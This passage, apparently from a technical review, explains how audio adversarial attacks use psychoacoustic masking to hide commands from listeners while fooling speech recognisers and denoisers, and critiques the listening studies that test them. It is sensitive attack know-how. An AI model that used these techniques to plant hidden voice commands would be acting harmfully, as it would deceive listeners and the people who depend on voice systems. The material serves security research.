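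The room left for the change is Φ = H − D, where H is the threshold and D is the level of the change made so far, both on the same decibel scale. The attack adds a tolerance λ to Φ, sets negative results to zero and rescales the results to factors from 0 to 1. For example, if Φ in four bins is 30, 10, −5 and −25 dB, the changes in the last two bins are already above the threshold. With λ = 0, the factors are 1, 0.33, 0 and 0. With λ = 20 dB, they are 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, so the change in the third bin can keep growing although it has passed the threshold. A second factor, calculated from H alone, further reduces the changes where the threshold is low.

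A factor of zero stops further changes in a bin but does not undo earlier ones, and changes in one bin can also affect adjacent bins. The method therefore makes audible changes less likely but does not rule them out. A tolerance of 20 dB, which Schönherr and colleagues used in several tests, allows an amplitude ten times the threshold before the factor reaches zero.

The attack also adjusted the timing of the hidden sentence. People can say the same words at different speeds, so Kaldi transcribes many different sequences of speech sounds as the same text. Forced alignment picks the sequence that best fits the existing recording, which then needs less alteration. When the attack ignored the masking thresholds, its changes exceeded them by 11.6 dB on average. Scaling the gradient with λ = 20 dB reduced that to 7.0 dB, and forced alignment reduced it to 5.5 dB. Forced alignment also lowered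 the word error rate, measured against the attacker's sentence, from 64% to 36%.

In the published version of the paper, Schönherr and colleagues add that the same rules for calculating the thresholds apply to speech and music. The amount of masking still differs. With the same tolerance and number of iterations, the average excess was 3.4 dB in music and 5.5 dB in speech, probably because music has fewer gaps.

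Makarov and colleagues use the same scaling in their attack on speech enhancement, alongside the L2 bound. If δ exceeds the bound, the attack multiplies all of δ by a single factor, so well-hidden parts shrink as much as audible ones. They calculate the masking threshold from the noisy recording that the enhancement system receives, so background noise can help hide the perturbation.

### Penalising what rises above the threshold

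The L∞ bound in the first stage of Qin and colleagues' attack starts at 2,000 on the 16-bit scale. When the recogniser outputs the target sentence, the attack lowers the bound by at least a fifth and tries again. The second stage replaces the bound with a penalty, which the attack adds to the recogniser's loss:

$$\ell_{\text{total}} = \ell_{\text{recogniser}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\left(\bar{p}_\delta(k) - \theta(k),\,0\right)$$

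Here K is the number of bins. The penalty is a hinge loss, which is zero up to a limit and then rises linearly. If the threshold is 60 dB in three bins and δ has levels of 50, 62 and 70 dB, the bins contribute 0, 2 and 10. Lowering the first bin further would not reduce the penalty, so the attack can use any level up to the threshold.

The weight α sets how much the penalty counts relative to the recogniser's loss, and it starts at 0.05. Every 20 iterations, the attack checks whether the recogniser outputs the target sentence. If it does, α rises by 20%, which pushes the attack to reduce audible noise further. Every 50 iterations, the attack lowers α by 20% if the recogniser no longer outputs the target. The longer interval gives a failing attack time to recover before α falls.

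The software compares powers rather than the decibels in the equation above, because Qin and colleagues found that the logarithms could make the optimisation unstable. This changes which violations add most to the penalty. Exceeding a threshold of 70 dB by 1 dB adds about 2.6 million units of power, while exceeding a threshold of 10 dB by 20 dB adds only about 1,000, even though the second violation would be much easier to hear. The penalty is therefore weakest in quiet passages, which may be one reason listeners could still sometimes pick out the original when they heard both versions.

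*An Integrated Algorithm* uses a similar penalty but includes it from the first iteration, so the search never settles on a noisy solution that must be repaired later. The penalty's weight starts small enough for the attack to succeed on any clip, however noisy the result. It rises after a run of successes and falls only after a much longer run of failures.

### Equalising each step

The attack by Abdullah and colleagues changes the strength of individual frequencies in δ, as an equaliser does with music. In each iteration, it computes a step for the waveform, converts the step to a spectrogram and sets every bin's magnitude to the masking threshold while keeping its phase. It then converts the result back into a waveform, scales it and adds it to the recording without clipping.

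The conversion back to a waveform is approximate. Each sample belongs to several overlapping frames, so after the magnitudes have changed, usually no waveform fits all the new magnitudes. Abdullah and colleagues use the Griffin-Lim algorithm, a standard method for finding a waveform that fits them as well as possible.

According to their written description, equalisation affects only the bins that violate the threshold, but their formula sets every bin to the threshold, which amplifies the bins that were below it. The limit also applies to each step, not to the sum of the steps. If the attack scales every step to a tenth of the threshold amplitude, 10 steps in the same direction reach the threshold and 20 exceed it by 6 dB.

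Abdullah and colleagues present their method as necessary for fully end-to-end recognisers, which work directly on the waveform and learn their own features. They argue that the two earlier attacks need a recogniser that computes a spectrogram. That is true of Schönherr and colleagues' attack as they built it, because the scaling happens inside the recogniser's spectrogram step. It does not seem true of Qin and colleagues' attack, whose penalty depends only on δ and the original recording, so an attacker can calculate both spectrograms without the recogniser. Schwarzer and colleagues also used a masking limit to attack Demucs, which works on waveforms end to end.

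### Projecting below a lowered threshold

Schwarzer and colleagues treat the threshold as a hard limit. After each step, they convert δ to a spectrogram and compare every bin with its threshold. Bins below the threshold stay as they are. For the others, they multiply the magnitude by

$$10^{(\theta - p_\delta)/20}$$

and keep the phase. For instance, a bin at 70 dB with a threshold of 60 dB keeps about 32% of its amplitude, which brings it down to exactly 60 dB. This procedure, called projection, plays the same role as clipping in an L∞ attack, but with a separate limit for each frequency and moment. They also tried a variant of Qin and colleagues' penalty, which worked less well for their denoisers.

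They say the projected δ always satisfies the threshold, but this is probably only approximately true, because the overlapping frames that complicate Abdullah and colleagues' conversion also affect this conversion.

Before projecting, they lower the entire threshold by 12 dB, which reduces the permitted amplitude to a quarter. They do this because listeners could detect earlier attacks based on the unmodified threshold. In the worked example, the limit at 1,000 Hz falls from 71.6 to 59.6 dB.

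One likely reason a margin is needed is that the calculation checks each bin separately, whereas the ear combines the energy of sounds close together in frequency. Around 1,000 Hz, one Bark contains about 20 of the bins that Qin and colleagues use. If every bin within half a Bark of the 80 dB masker held noise at that bin's threshold, the noise would total about 81 dB, as strong as the tone meant to hide it and clearly audible. Actual perturbations need not fill every bin, and Schwarzer and colleagues' bins are four times as wide, so fewer of them fall within one Bark. Even so, keeping every bin below its threshold does not guarantee that the total is inaudible.

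### More energy can sound quieter

The clip from the previous section has four seconds of speech at a typical amplitude of 2,000 and a one-second pause with room noise at 10. An L∞ attack with ε = 100 that stays at the bound adds the same amount of noise throughout the clip. A masked attack could instead keep the perturbation δ 15 dB below the speech, with a similar spectrum, and 10 dB below the room noise in the pause.

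| | L∞ perturbation | Masked perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical amplitude during speech | 100 | 356 |
| Typical amplitude in the pause | 100 | 3 |
| L2 norm | about 28,300 | about 90,100 |
| SNR over the whole clip | 25 dB | 15 dB |
| Level in the pause relative to room noise | +20 dB | −10 dB |

The masked perturbation has ten times the energy of the L∞ perturbation and a much lower SNR, but it would probably be harder to hear because nearly all its energy coincides with speech. The L∞ perturbation is easier to notice in the pause.

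The same thing happens within a single frame. With the 80 dB masker at 1,000 Hz and no other sound, the model allows narrow-band noise of 71 dB close to the masker. At 3,000 Hz, the masker has almost no effect and the threshold is about −4 dB, so a 20 dB tone would be clearly audible. The noise has more than 100,000 times the power of the tone, so ranking the two by a norm would get their audibility the wrong way round. A flat hiss can be audible while someone is speaking for the same reason, because it has energy between and above the strong frequencies of the voice, where the threshold is low.

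An L∞ bound prevents the attacker from exploiting this difference. With ε = 100, the masked perturbation in the table would exceed the bound throughout the speech, although that is where it is best hidden. Raising ε enough to allow this perturbation would also permit much louder noise in the pause. Qin and colleagues avoid the problem by removing the bound in the second stage.

Masking allows a perturbation to have more energy but does not require it. In *An Integrated Algorithm*, the attacks that used masking had higher SNRs than the L2 attack, so they added less energy, but they reproduced the target text less accurately.

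### What the model assumes about playback and listeners

A masking threshold is an estimate of how loud a sound must be for a listener to hear it over another sound. It depends partly on playback volume, which an audio file doesn't specify, so the attacker has to assume one. Qin and colleagues set the strongest frequency bin to 96 dB and Schönherr and colleagues set it to 95 dB, both far above the level of normal conversation. Schwarzer and colleagues convert sample values directly to sound pressure, which still assumes a particular volume setting.

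Assuming a high volume is cautious in pauses, where faint noise may fall below the threshold in quiet at a normal volume. But at frequencies above a loud sound, the assumption allows too much perturbation, because louder maskers hide a wider range. Turning the volume down can therefore expose a perturbation that was hidden. In the worked example, a perturbation one Bark above the 80 dB masker can reach 59.4 dB and stay hidden. If the listener turns the volume down by 20 dB, the masker falls to 60 dB and the perturbation to 39.4 dB, but the masking threshold given by the model's formula falls to 32 dB. The perturbation is then more than 7 dB above the threshold.

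Normalisation can create a similar problem within one recording. Qin and colleagues write the maximum in their formula as a maximum over frequencies. If software applied it to each frame separately, the faint room noise in a pause would also peak at 96 dB, and the model would assign it the wide masking range of a very loud sound. Schönherr and colleagues define their reference over the whole recording, so quiet passages stay at a lower level than loud ones.

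Long frames also cause errors. A 128 ms frame gets one threshold for each frequency, even if a loud word starts near its end. Noise spread across the frame can then be audible before the word begins, because pre-masking lasts only about 20 ms. Engineers call this fault pre-echo, and it also occurs in MP3 files. Overlapping frames reduce it, because earlier frames cover some of the same moments without the word and have lower thresholds.

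The formulas also describe an average listener with normal hearing. Researchers derived them from experiments in which people listened for simple test sounds, such as one tone next to another. The threshold is usually the level at which people detect the sound in a fixed share of trials, often half, so sounds slightly below it are sometimes audible. Some people also hear better than the average. Speech is more complicated than the test sounds, and the formulas add up the effects of its maskers as though each acted alone.

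The masking calculation assumes that the listener receives the spectrum stored in the file. Small loudspeakers reproduce low frequencies poorly, so if a perturbation at 400 Hz relies on a masker at 200 Hz, a phone may weaken the masker much more than the perturbation and make the perturbation audible. Good headphones reproduce the stored spectrum more accurately. The calculation also leaves out background noise around the listener, which helps the attacker by masking some of the perturbation.

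In their attack, Schönherr and colleagues feed the file directly to the recogniser, with no loudspeaker, microphone or compression in between. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that real playback equipment distorts sound, adjusts its volume automatically and compresses it, any of which could weaken the perturbation. Automatic volume control can also make the perturbation easier to hear by amplifying quiet passages, where little masks it. Compression may be a particular problem for a masked attack, because an MP3 encoder discards detail below a threshold very similar to the masking threshold the attack uses.

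## What listeners hear in norm-bounded and masked attacks

A masking threshold only predicts what people will hear, so researchers also play the altered recordings to listeners. People easily notice norm-bounded attacks that insert whole sentences. They notice masked attacks much less often, though many listeners still do better than guessing when they can compare a clip with the original. The results depend so much on the question asked and the recordings used that "imperceptible" means little without a description of the test.

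### What each test can show

| Test | What the listener does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Single-clip question | Hears one recording and says whether it is noisy or natural | Whether the recording arouses suspicion by itself |
| Paired choice | Hears two versions and picks the original or the more natural one | Whether people can tell which version someone altered |
| Same-or-different | Hears two recordings and says whether they are identical | Whether people notice a difference and are sure enough to report it |
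| ABX | Hears both versions, then one of them again, and says which it was | Whether people can hear any difference at all |
| MUSHRA | Rates several versions against the original, from 0 to 100 | How much worse each version sounds |
| Mean opinion score | Rates a recording or a pair on a short scale, which researchers then average | The average impression |
| Transcription | Writes down the words | Whether people still understand the speech |

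Single-clip and same-or-different tests need untouched recordings as controls, because some people report noise or differences that aren't there. In *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022), which attacks software that rates speech quality, 35 people judged 30 pairs, 21 with an altered clip and 9 identical. Someone who answered "different" every time would be right 70% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether listeners heard the alterations. Measuring that requires comparing how often they answered "different" for altered pairs and for identical ones.

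Paired choice and ABX avoid this problem because guessing scores 50% on average, whatever the listener's habits. The two tests measure slightly different things. Someone who hears a difference but mistakes the altered version for the original gets a paired choice wrong but can still pass an ABX test.

Average ratings can hide differences between listeners. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) uses a similarity scale from 1 (identical) to 5 (dissimilar). An average of 1.4 could mean that four in ten listeners heard a slight difference, or that one in ten heard a very large one. In the same study, listeners also made 45,000 comparisons, choosing which of two altered versions sounded closer to the original. These comparisons rank attacks against each other, but even the version judged closer may contain clearly audible changes.

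### Understanding the words is a weak test

Some early studies checked only whether people still understood the recording. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a model that recognises one-second spoken commands such as "yes" and "stop". They changed only the lower 8 bits of some of the 16-bit samples, so no sample moved by more than 255 steps. The model output the attacker's target word 87% of the time. Then 23 people labelled 1,500 of the successful clips without knowing the original or target words. They chose the original word for 89% of the clips, the target word for 0.6% and some other word for 9.4%.

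The result shows that listeners and the model recognised different words, but it doesn't show that the noise was inaudible. Alzantot and colleagues expected listeners to hear it as background noise. They report no results for untouched clips, so it's unclear how many of the errors came from the attack. In *SirenAttack* (2019), which used the same collection of commands, listeners correctly identified 93.5% of untouched clips and 92.0% of adversarial ones. By this rough comparison, the perturbation probably didn't cause most of the errors in the earlier study.

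*SirenAttack* also reports that about 49% of participants found the adversarial clips at least a little noisy, but only 7% thought the noise came from the clips themselves. The paper calls the attack stealthy on this basis, which is reasonable if "stealthy" means avoiding suspicion rather than being inaudible.

Schönherr and colleagues ran a more careful transcription test of their masked attack on Kaldi. They had 22 people listen through headphones in a soundproofed chamber and type what they heard in 21 clips. Nine clips were untouched, nine were adversarial and three contained only the perturbation. Listeners could replay the clips, and the researchers corrected typing errors before scoring.

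The listeners' word error rate was 12.59% for the untouched clips and 12.61% for the adversarial ones. Both rates are high partly because none of the listeners was a native English speaker and the sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal*. When Schönherr and colleagues compared the answers with the attacker's hidden text, the error rate was far above 100%, and the only matches were common words, such as "is" and "the", that were also in the original. Nobody recognised any speech in the clips that contained only the perturbation.

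This is good evidence that listeners couldn't understand the hidden command, but people can transcribe speech through obvious hiss, and they can detect speech that they cannot transcribe. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) tested sounds that machines recognise as speech but that people tend to take for noise. The researchers asked participants whether each clip contained speech, rather than what it said, and included closely matched clips without speech. Participants were right 62.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 91% of them scored above 50%.

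### Three questions about the same attack

Qin and colleagues compared their masked attack with Carlini and Wagner's in three experiments. They randomly selected 100 of their 1,000 adversarial clips and used Carlini and Wagner's method to insert the same target sentences into the same recordings. Both attacks fooled the recogniser every time, so success rates could not explain any difference in how they sounded.

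They recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded 3 who got questions with obvious answers wrong. Each person took part in one experiment with 20 tasks. In the instructions, they asked participants to use headphones but didn't explain the purpose of the study. Participants could replay the clips.

| Question | Control | Masked attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
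|---|---|---|---|
| Does this single clip contain any background noise? ("yes") | 19% for untouched clips | 23% | 66% |
| Which of these two clips sounds more natural? (original chosen) | 50% expected from guessing | 66% | 82% |
| Are these two clips identical? ("yes") | 85% for truly identical pairs | 76% | 24% |

Qin and colleagues consider the first experiment the most realistic, because a victim would normally hear only the altered recording. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, but the masked clips may still have sounded less clean than the originals. If the participants and tasks were evenly divided, each type of clip received about 170 answers. The margin of error on the difference would then be about 9 percentage points, so the true increase could be as high as 13 points.

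In the second experiment, listeners preferred the original to the masked version 66% of the time, so the masked attack does not meet the strict definition of imperceptible. Still, when listeners compared the two attacks directly, they preferred the masked version to Carlini and Wagner's 83% of the time, about as often as they preferred the original to Carlini and Wagner's.

The three experiments have different baselines, but a simple correction for guessing makes them easier to compare. Suppose that listeners either hear the perturbation and answer correctly, or don't hear it and answer as they would for a control. If p is the observed rate of detection and g is the rate without any perturbation, the share of trials in which they heard it is

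$$h = \frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

For the masked attack, h is about 5% in the noise question, 32% in the paired choice and 11% in the same-or-different test. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, it is 58%, 64% and 72%. These are not literal detection rates, because real hearing isn't all-or-nothing, but they show how much the result depends on the question. A listener with a faint impression that one clip is cleaner can use it in a paired choice, but may well answer "identical" in the same-or-different test because the impression seems too weak to report.

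Participants improved slightly with practice and were about 3% better at telling adversarial clips from clean ones in the second half of the experiment. This improvement was statistically significant. However, 20 short tasks are little training, and someone who knew what to listen for might improve more.

### Quality ratings depend on the worst clip

Schönherr and colleagues also used a MUSHRA (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor) test, in which listeners know which recording is the original and rate several unlabelled versions against it. One version is a hidden copy of the original, which should score close to 100. Another, the anchor, is deliberately poor and gives listeners a low reference point.

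The test had nine sets of recordings, three each of speech, music and birdsong. Every set included masked attacks with tolerances of 0, 20 and 40 dB. The anchor was the same attack without the masking model. Thirty people took part, again in a soundproofed chamber with headphones. The researchers excluded three of them under the usual rules for listeners who too often mark down the hidden original or give the anchor a near-perfect score.

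The hidden original almost always scored 100, and the anchor always came last. The masked versions scored significantly higher than the anchor overall, but usually lower than the original. In one of the birdsong sets, listeners often gave the masked versions more than 80 points, close to the original's score. Masked versions with a tolerance of 0 dB scored slightly better on average than those with larger tolerances, but only the difference from 40 dB was significant.

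These scores don't measure audibility in absolute terms, because listeners tend to spread their ratings between the best and worst versions in a set. A much noisier anchor could make the same masked clip seem almost perfect. The usual MUSHRA anchor is the original with its high frequencies removed, which sounds muffled, so it is a poor reference for judging hiss. *Dompteur* (2021), a study of a defence for speech recognisers, instead used an anchor that sounded similar to its adversarial clips but noisier.

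Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, raise the more basic objection that engineers use MUSHRA mainly for audio of intermediate quality and have separate tests for small impairments, which is what adversarial perturbations are supposed to be.

### Quiet recordings expose the perturbation

Vadillo and Santana's experiment shows how much the choice of recording matters. They attacked a model that recognises one-second spoken commands, first using a separate perturbation for each clip. These perturbations were so quiet that the researchers considered them "undoubtedly imperceptible". They then tried the harder task of creating one perturbation that worked on any recording of a particular command, and limited its L2 norm to 0.1.

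Vadillo and Santana used the same peak-to-peak measure as Carlini and Wagner, for which earlier work had treated levels below −32 dB as acceptable. Apart from the clips without speech, the average for every command was below −40 dB, and about 90% or more of the clips were below −32 dB. But when they compared average levels instead of peaks and looked separately at the parts before and after the spoken word, the perturbation in those parts was above −20 dB in about half of the clips.

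Eighteen people then took an ABX test with six trials each. Vadillo and Santana divided the original clips into three groups by their average level, and each person heard clips from only one group.

| Level of the original clip | Correct ABX answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 of 36 (97.2%) | 85–99% |
| Medium | 33 of 36 (91.7%) | 78–98% |
| High | 20 of 36 (55.6%) | 38–72% |

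The L2 bound probably explains most of the pattern, because it doesn't depend on how loud the clip is. If the samples run from −1 to 1, a norm of 0.1 over one second allows the perturbation a typical amplitude of about 26 steps on the 16-bit scale. The low group had average amplitudes below about 316 steps, so the perturbation could be only 22 dB quieter than the speech, or less in the quietest clips. In the high group, which started at about 3,160 steps, it was at least 42 dB quieter.

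Participants also rated single clips for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 4 allowed for noise that a cheap microphone or the surroundings might have caused. Overall, 65.5% of the clean clips scored 4 or 5, compared with 33% of the adversarial ones. In the low group, 86.9% of the adversarial clips scored 1 or 2. In the high group, the adversarial clips scored 4 or 5 slightly more often than the clean ones, probably by chance.

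The perturbations did not affect comprehension. Participants named the wrong command in only 13 of 216 cases, and 9 of those errors were on clean clips. The perturbations would therefore have passed a transcription test, even though listeners identified them almost every time in an ABX test.

Six people per group are too few to represent listeners in general, but the gap between 97% and 56% is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. A later version of the study used 36 listeners, according to *Seeking a Way of Preventing Audio Models for AI Machine Learning*, a summary on the security research site SoS-VO. Vadillo and Santana's page of samples, also called *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, includes a clip with a perturbation at −35 dB by the usual measure and −8 dB by the one they propose.

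### An ABX test with audio professionals

Schwarzer and colleagues tested their masked attacks on speech denoisers with 15 audio and multimedia researchers from an industrial laboratory, who should be harder to fool than most people. The listeners used their own equipment, and the team recommended headphones but didn't check that everyone wore them.

Each participant compared the same 12 pairs of five-second clips. All the recordings had reverberation and some background noise, 30 or 50 dB below the speech. Two further pairs had obvious damage, to check that participants were paying attention. For the test clips, Schwarzer and colleagues used their strictest masking limit. They set this limit 16 dB below the calculated threshold, compared with 12 dB in their main experiments, and assumed that masking fades twice as fast after a loud sound.

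Participants chose correctly 59% of the time. Whether that is better than guessing depends on how one treats the variation between people and clips. The result would be clearly significant if all 180 answers were independent, but they aren't, because the same 15 people and 12 clips recur, and one unusually noisy clip could raise everyone's score.

Schwarzer and colleagues therefore used a bootstrap, repeating the analysis many times with a new set of participants and, separately, a new set of clips drawn at random from those in the study. The lower limit of the resulting 95% interval was 47.8%, just below the 50% expected from guessing. They acknowledge that a less conservative test might find a significant difference.

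They conclude that the attacks are generally imperceptible, though this varies between participants and clips. The data are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it, because they fit a true score of 70% equally well if the uncertainty is about as large upwards as downwards. Some variation between participants would also occur by chance. If 15 people guessed on 12 trials each, there would be roughly a 25% chance that at least one of them got 10 or more right. Only more trials with the highest scorers could show whether they heard the perturbation.

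The two studies also don't show that the newer attack is harder to hear, even though its 59% is lower than the 66% in Qin and colleagues' paired choice. The 59% comes from an ABX test, which is harder because the listener has to remember two versions and match a third to one of them. In a standard model from signal detection theory, which treats each hearing as a separate noisy impression, people who score 66% in a paired choice would score only about 54% in ABX, and 59% in ABX corresponds to about 75% in a paired choice. The conversion is rough, and the listeners, recordings and tasks all differed.

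The same participants also transcribed recordings, mainly to test whether the attacks worked. They could understand the altered recordings reasonably well before denoising but almost nothing afterwards, so the perturbation had caused the denoiser to destroy intelligible speech.

### Why people still detect masked perturbations

Listeners hear some masked attacks partly because many of these attacks exceed the masking threshold. Schönherr and colleagues' scaling and Qin and colleagues' penalty discourage violations but do not rule them out. An audible attack may therefore mean that the optimiser failed to keep the perturbation below the threshold, even if the masking model is right.

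The masking threshold itself also seems too high. When Schwarzer and colleagues compared masking limits on a moderately noisy recording, even a limit 8 dB below the threshold left audible crackling, which disappeared as they tightened the limit further. This result comes from their own informal listening, but it is consistent with the two earlier user studies.

A recording also gives people many chances to notice something, because a perturbation can continue for a whole sentence. Suppose that a five-second clip has 20 separate moments at which the listener has a 3% chance of hearing the perturbation. The chance of hearing it at least once is

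$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 46\%$$

Someone who can replay the clip has even more chances to hear the artefacts, and can concentrate on the pause or quiet consonant that seemed odd the first time.

Difficult tasks make this worse, because an attack that has to replace a whole sentence is more likely to use everything the threshold allows. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that this is why listeners could detect earlier masked attacks.

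### How the test conditions move the result

People judge noise partly by comparison with other sounds they have just heard. In Qin and colleagues' main study, participants reported noise in 19% of the untouched clips. In a separate study of their over-the-air attacks, which were much noisier, participants reported it in only 6% of the untouched clips. Qin and colleagues think the obviously noisy clips made the untouched ones easier to recognise. The same effect may have helped their masked attack in the main study, if participants heard it alongside the hiss of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Without that contrast, they might have reported more noise in the masked clips, and perhaps in the untouched ones too.

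Listeners' answers also depend on what researchers tell them. Qin and colleagues told participants in the paired choice that one clip was a modified version of the other, which invites them to search for faults. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* gave listeners more help with its over-the-air clips by revealing that the clips contained a hidden voice and then offering eight possible phrases. For five of the six clips, only one or two of the 25 participants picked the right phrase, no better than the roughly three expected from guessing. This is stronger evidence that the phrase was hidden than a failure to report it unprompted would be, but it doesn't show whether people heard the noise.

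Poor listening conditions usually favour the attacker. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* surveyed 25 colleagues and friends, who answered in a web browser on any device they liked, including phones. Its masked attacks did better with listeners than the L2 attacks. A small phone speaker or a noisy room could have hidden faint differences, so the survey can't show that the masked clips would pass on good headphones. But if people notice a perturbation even in such conditions, that is strong evidence that it is audible. Testing on phones is still useful if the intended victim would hear the attack on one.

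The choice of clips can bias a listening test for or against a study's claim. Schönherr and colleagues used only attacks that succeeded within 500 iterations, which may have left out recordings that needed more noise. *Dompteur* chose the successful examples with the highest SNR, so its listeners heard the attacks at their quietest. This was a cautious choice for a study trying to show that its defence makes attacks audible, but it would have favoured a study trying to show that an attack is hard to hear.

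Small studies are especially likely to make an attack seem imperceptible, because the usual statistical test assumes listeners are guessing until enough answers show otherwise. In Vadillo and Santana's group with loud clips, at least 24 of the 36 answers had to be correct for a significant result. If people could identify the altered clip 60% of the time, a test of that size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 59% requires about 190 independent answers, and more if the same people and clips recur.

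Researchers who want to show that nobody can hear an attack would do better to set the highest acceptable detection rate in advance, say 55% correct in an ABX test, and collect enough answers to rule out anything higher. None of the studies described here did this.

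## What pushes a perturbation back into the audible range

Masking works best when the attacker has the recording in advance, has full access to one recogniser and can feed it the file directly. Qin and colleagues' quietest attack had all these advantages. An attack usually needs a stronger perturbation if it also has to work when played aloud in a room, work on speech the attacker has never heard or get past a defence, but the recording can't mask any more of it.

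### Longer and less convenient targets

The baseline distortion an attack needs depends on the attacker's goal. Carlini and Wagner showed that making a recogniser output nothing takes far less distortion than making it output a lot of text.

*Dompteur* tests the effect of length more systematically by varying how many phones, the individual speech sounds that make up words, the attacker has to insert per second. In 20 attacks at each of 20 rates, the SNR fell as the rate rose, then levelled off beyond about 12 phones per second. The attacker has 200 ms to make each phone convincing at 5 phones per second, but only about 83 ms at 12. The study's main tests used an easy rate of about 4.8, with the target "send secret financial report" spread over roughly five seconds.

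The choice of hidden phrase also affects how loud the perturbation must be. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* hid three phrases in two four-second music clips and played them to DeepSpeech. The table gives the highest SNR at which each attack succeeded in all ten plays through a loudspeaker and all ten over FM radio.

| Target phrase | Cello suite by Bach | Pop song with vocals |
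|---|---|---|
| "hello world" | 9.3 dB | 11.8 dB |
| "open the door" | 5.3 dB | 13.4 dB |
| "ok google" | 0.2 dB | 2.6 dB |

"Ok google" has the fewest letters but needed by far the strongest perturbation. In the cello clip, the perturbation was almost as powerful as the music. This may be because "google" is rare in the ordinary sentences used to train speech recognisers, so DeepSpeech needs stronger evidence to transcribe it.

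Every phrase had a higher SNR in the pop song. The researchers suggest that speech sounds in the singing help form the target, although one sentence in their paper states the comparison backwards. Comparing two clips doesn't confirm this, because a recording with more power also gives a higher SNR for the same perturbation. But the idea fits Schönherr and colleagues' finding that an attack exceeds the masking threshold by less when it uses the version of the target that best matches the existing speech. Neither experiment varied only phonetic distance, meaning how different the target sounds from the original.

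Schwarzer and colleagues could turn a speech denoiser's output into gibberish while keeping the perturbation hidden, but they could not turn it into a different sentence. They measured success with STOI, a formula that estimates how intelligible speech is by comparing it with a clean version, with a maximum score of 1. Some outputs scored above 0.5 against the target sentence, yet a listener could hear at most a faint, robotic hint of it. Although a low STOI score reliably meant that speech was unintelligible, a high score did not mean that anyone could understand it. The attack may therefore have failed because it was optimising the wrong formula, and a better one might work within the same masking limit.

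### What a room costs

When a loudspeaker plays a recording, the microphone picks up the direct sound followed by many weaker reflections from the walls. An impulse response describes this pattern for one position in one room, and software can use it to add the same reflections to any recording. The perturbation δ depends on the exact shape of its waveform, so reflections can easily stop it from working. In Qin and colleagues' simulated rooms, neither Carlini and Wagner's attack nor their own masked attack produced any target sentences.

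They then built a version for rooms, using 1,000 simulated rooms to create the perturbations and 100 others to test them. The attack first finds a perturbation that works in one random room. It then raises the L∞ bound by 300 steps on the 16-bit scale and adjusts δ until it works in several rooms at once. An optional last stage adds the masking penalty. Qin and colleagues repeated their three listening experiments with the results:

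| | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Target sentence produced in simulated rooms | 63% | 50% |
| Listeners heard background noise in a single clip | 100% | 83% |
| Listeners picked out the original from a pair | 97% | 89% |
| Listeners judged the clip different from the original | 95% | 71% |

Listeners reported noise in only 6% of the untouched clips. After the previous section's correction for guessing, they heard the masked room attack in about 82% of single clips and 78% of paired choices. They heard the masked attack fed directly to the recogniser in 5% of single clips and 32% of paired choices. The unusually low rate for untouched clips doesn't explain the difference, because using the main study's 19% instead lowers the 82% only to 79%.

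Masking made the room attack sound cleaner, and listeners who compared the two versions found the masked one less distorted 91% of the time. But it also made the attack less reliable. The last stage worked for only 81% of the clips, and the 50% success rate appears to apply only to those. If the rest all failed, the overall rate was about 40%. Even that is high for these conditions, since the recogniser transcribed only 31% of the untouched sentences perfectly in the same rooms.

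The way the attack sets its masking penalty may explain why so much noise remained. The penalty's weight rises when δ works in a whole set of random rooms and falls when it doesn't. A harder task makes the attack fail more often, which lowers the weight and so weakens the penalty on audible noise. Qin and colleagues also tried allowing a stronger perturbation, but raising the L∞ bound by 400 steps instead of 300 increased the success rate without masking only from 63.0% to 64.6%.

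These were simulations, and the attack did not work fully in real rooms. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* used real equipment, with the loudspeaker about half a metre from the microphone. The researchers optimised δ for playback using 615 recorded impulse responses and added random noise. They also confined it to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, because loudspeakers and microphones may cut frequencies outside the audible range. This band contains much of the range in which human hearing is most sensitive, so a perturbation that suits the equipment also falls at frequencies people hear well.

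Simulating the rooms with impulse responses made the attack quieter. Without them, "hello world" needed an SNR of about −4 dB in both clips, so the perturbation was more than twice as powerful as the music. Including them raised the SNR by 13.5 dB for the cello and 15.6 dB for the song. Much of the noise in cruder over-the-air attacks may therefore come from failing to account for how rooms change sound.

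Attackers can also add less noise if they accept some failures. Requiring success in at least half of the plays instead of all of them raised the SNR by 0.4 to 6.1 dB, or 2.6 dB on average.

Depending on the clip, 32% to 56% of listeners noticed something abnormal, which they compared to a bad Skype connection, heavy compression or birds in the background. These rates are surprisingly low for perturbations this strong, and well below the 83% in Qin and colleagues' test. But "anything abnormal" is a narrower question than "any background noise", and listeners who don't know a piece of music can't easily tell which sounds belong to it. The test also included no unmodified clips, so we don't know how often listeners would have reported something abnormal anyway.

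The weakest perturbation, at 13.4 dB, seemed abnormal to 44% of listeners, compared with 32% for a stronger one at 11.8 dB. With only 25 people per clip, the difference could easily be chance.

Schwarzer and colleagues had an easier task in their simulated rooms, because they only had to make speech unintelligible and knew each room's impulse response in advance. They still had to relax their limit from 12 to 6 dB below the masking threshold, which doubles the permitted amplitude. This left slight crackling, though they think people would barely notice it in practice.

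### One perturbation for every recording

A masked perturbation is specific to one recording. An attacker who wants to disrupt a live call doesn't know what the speaker will say next, so the attack needs either a short delay to calculate δ or a universal perturbation that works on any speech.

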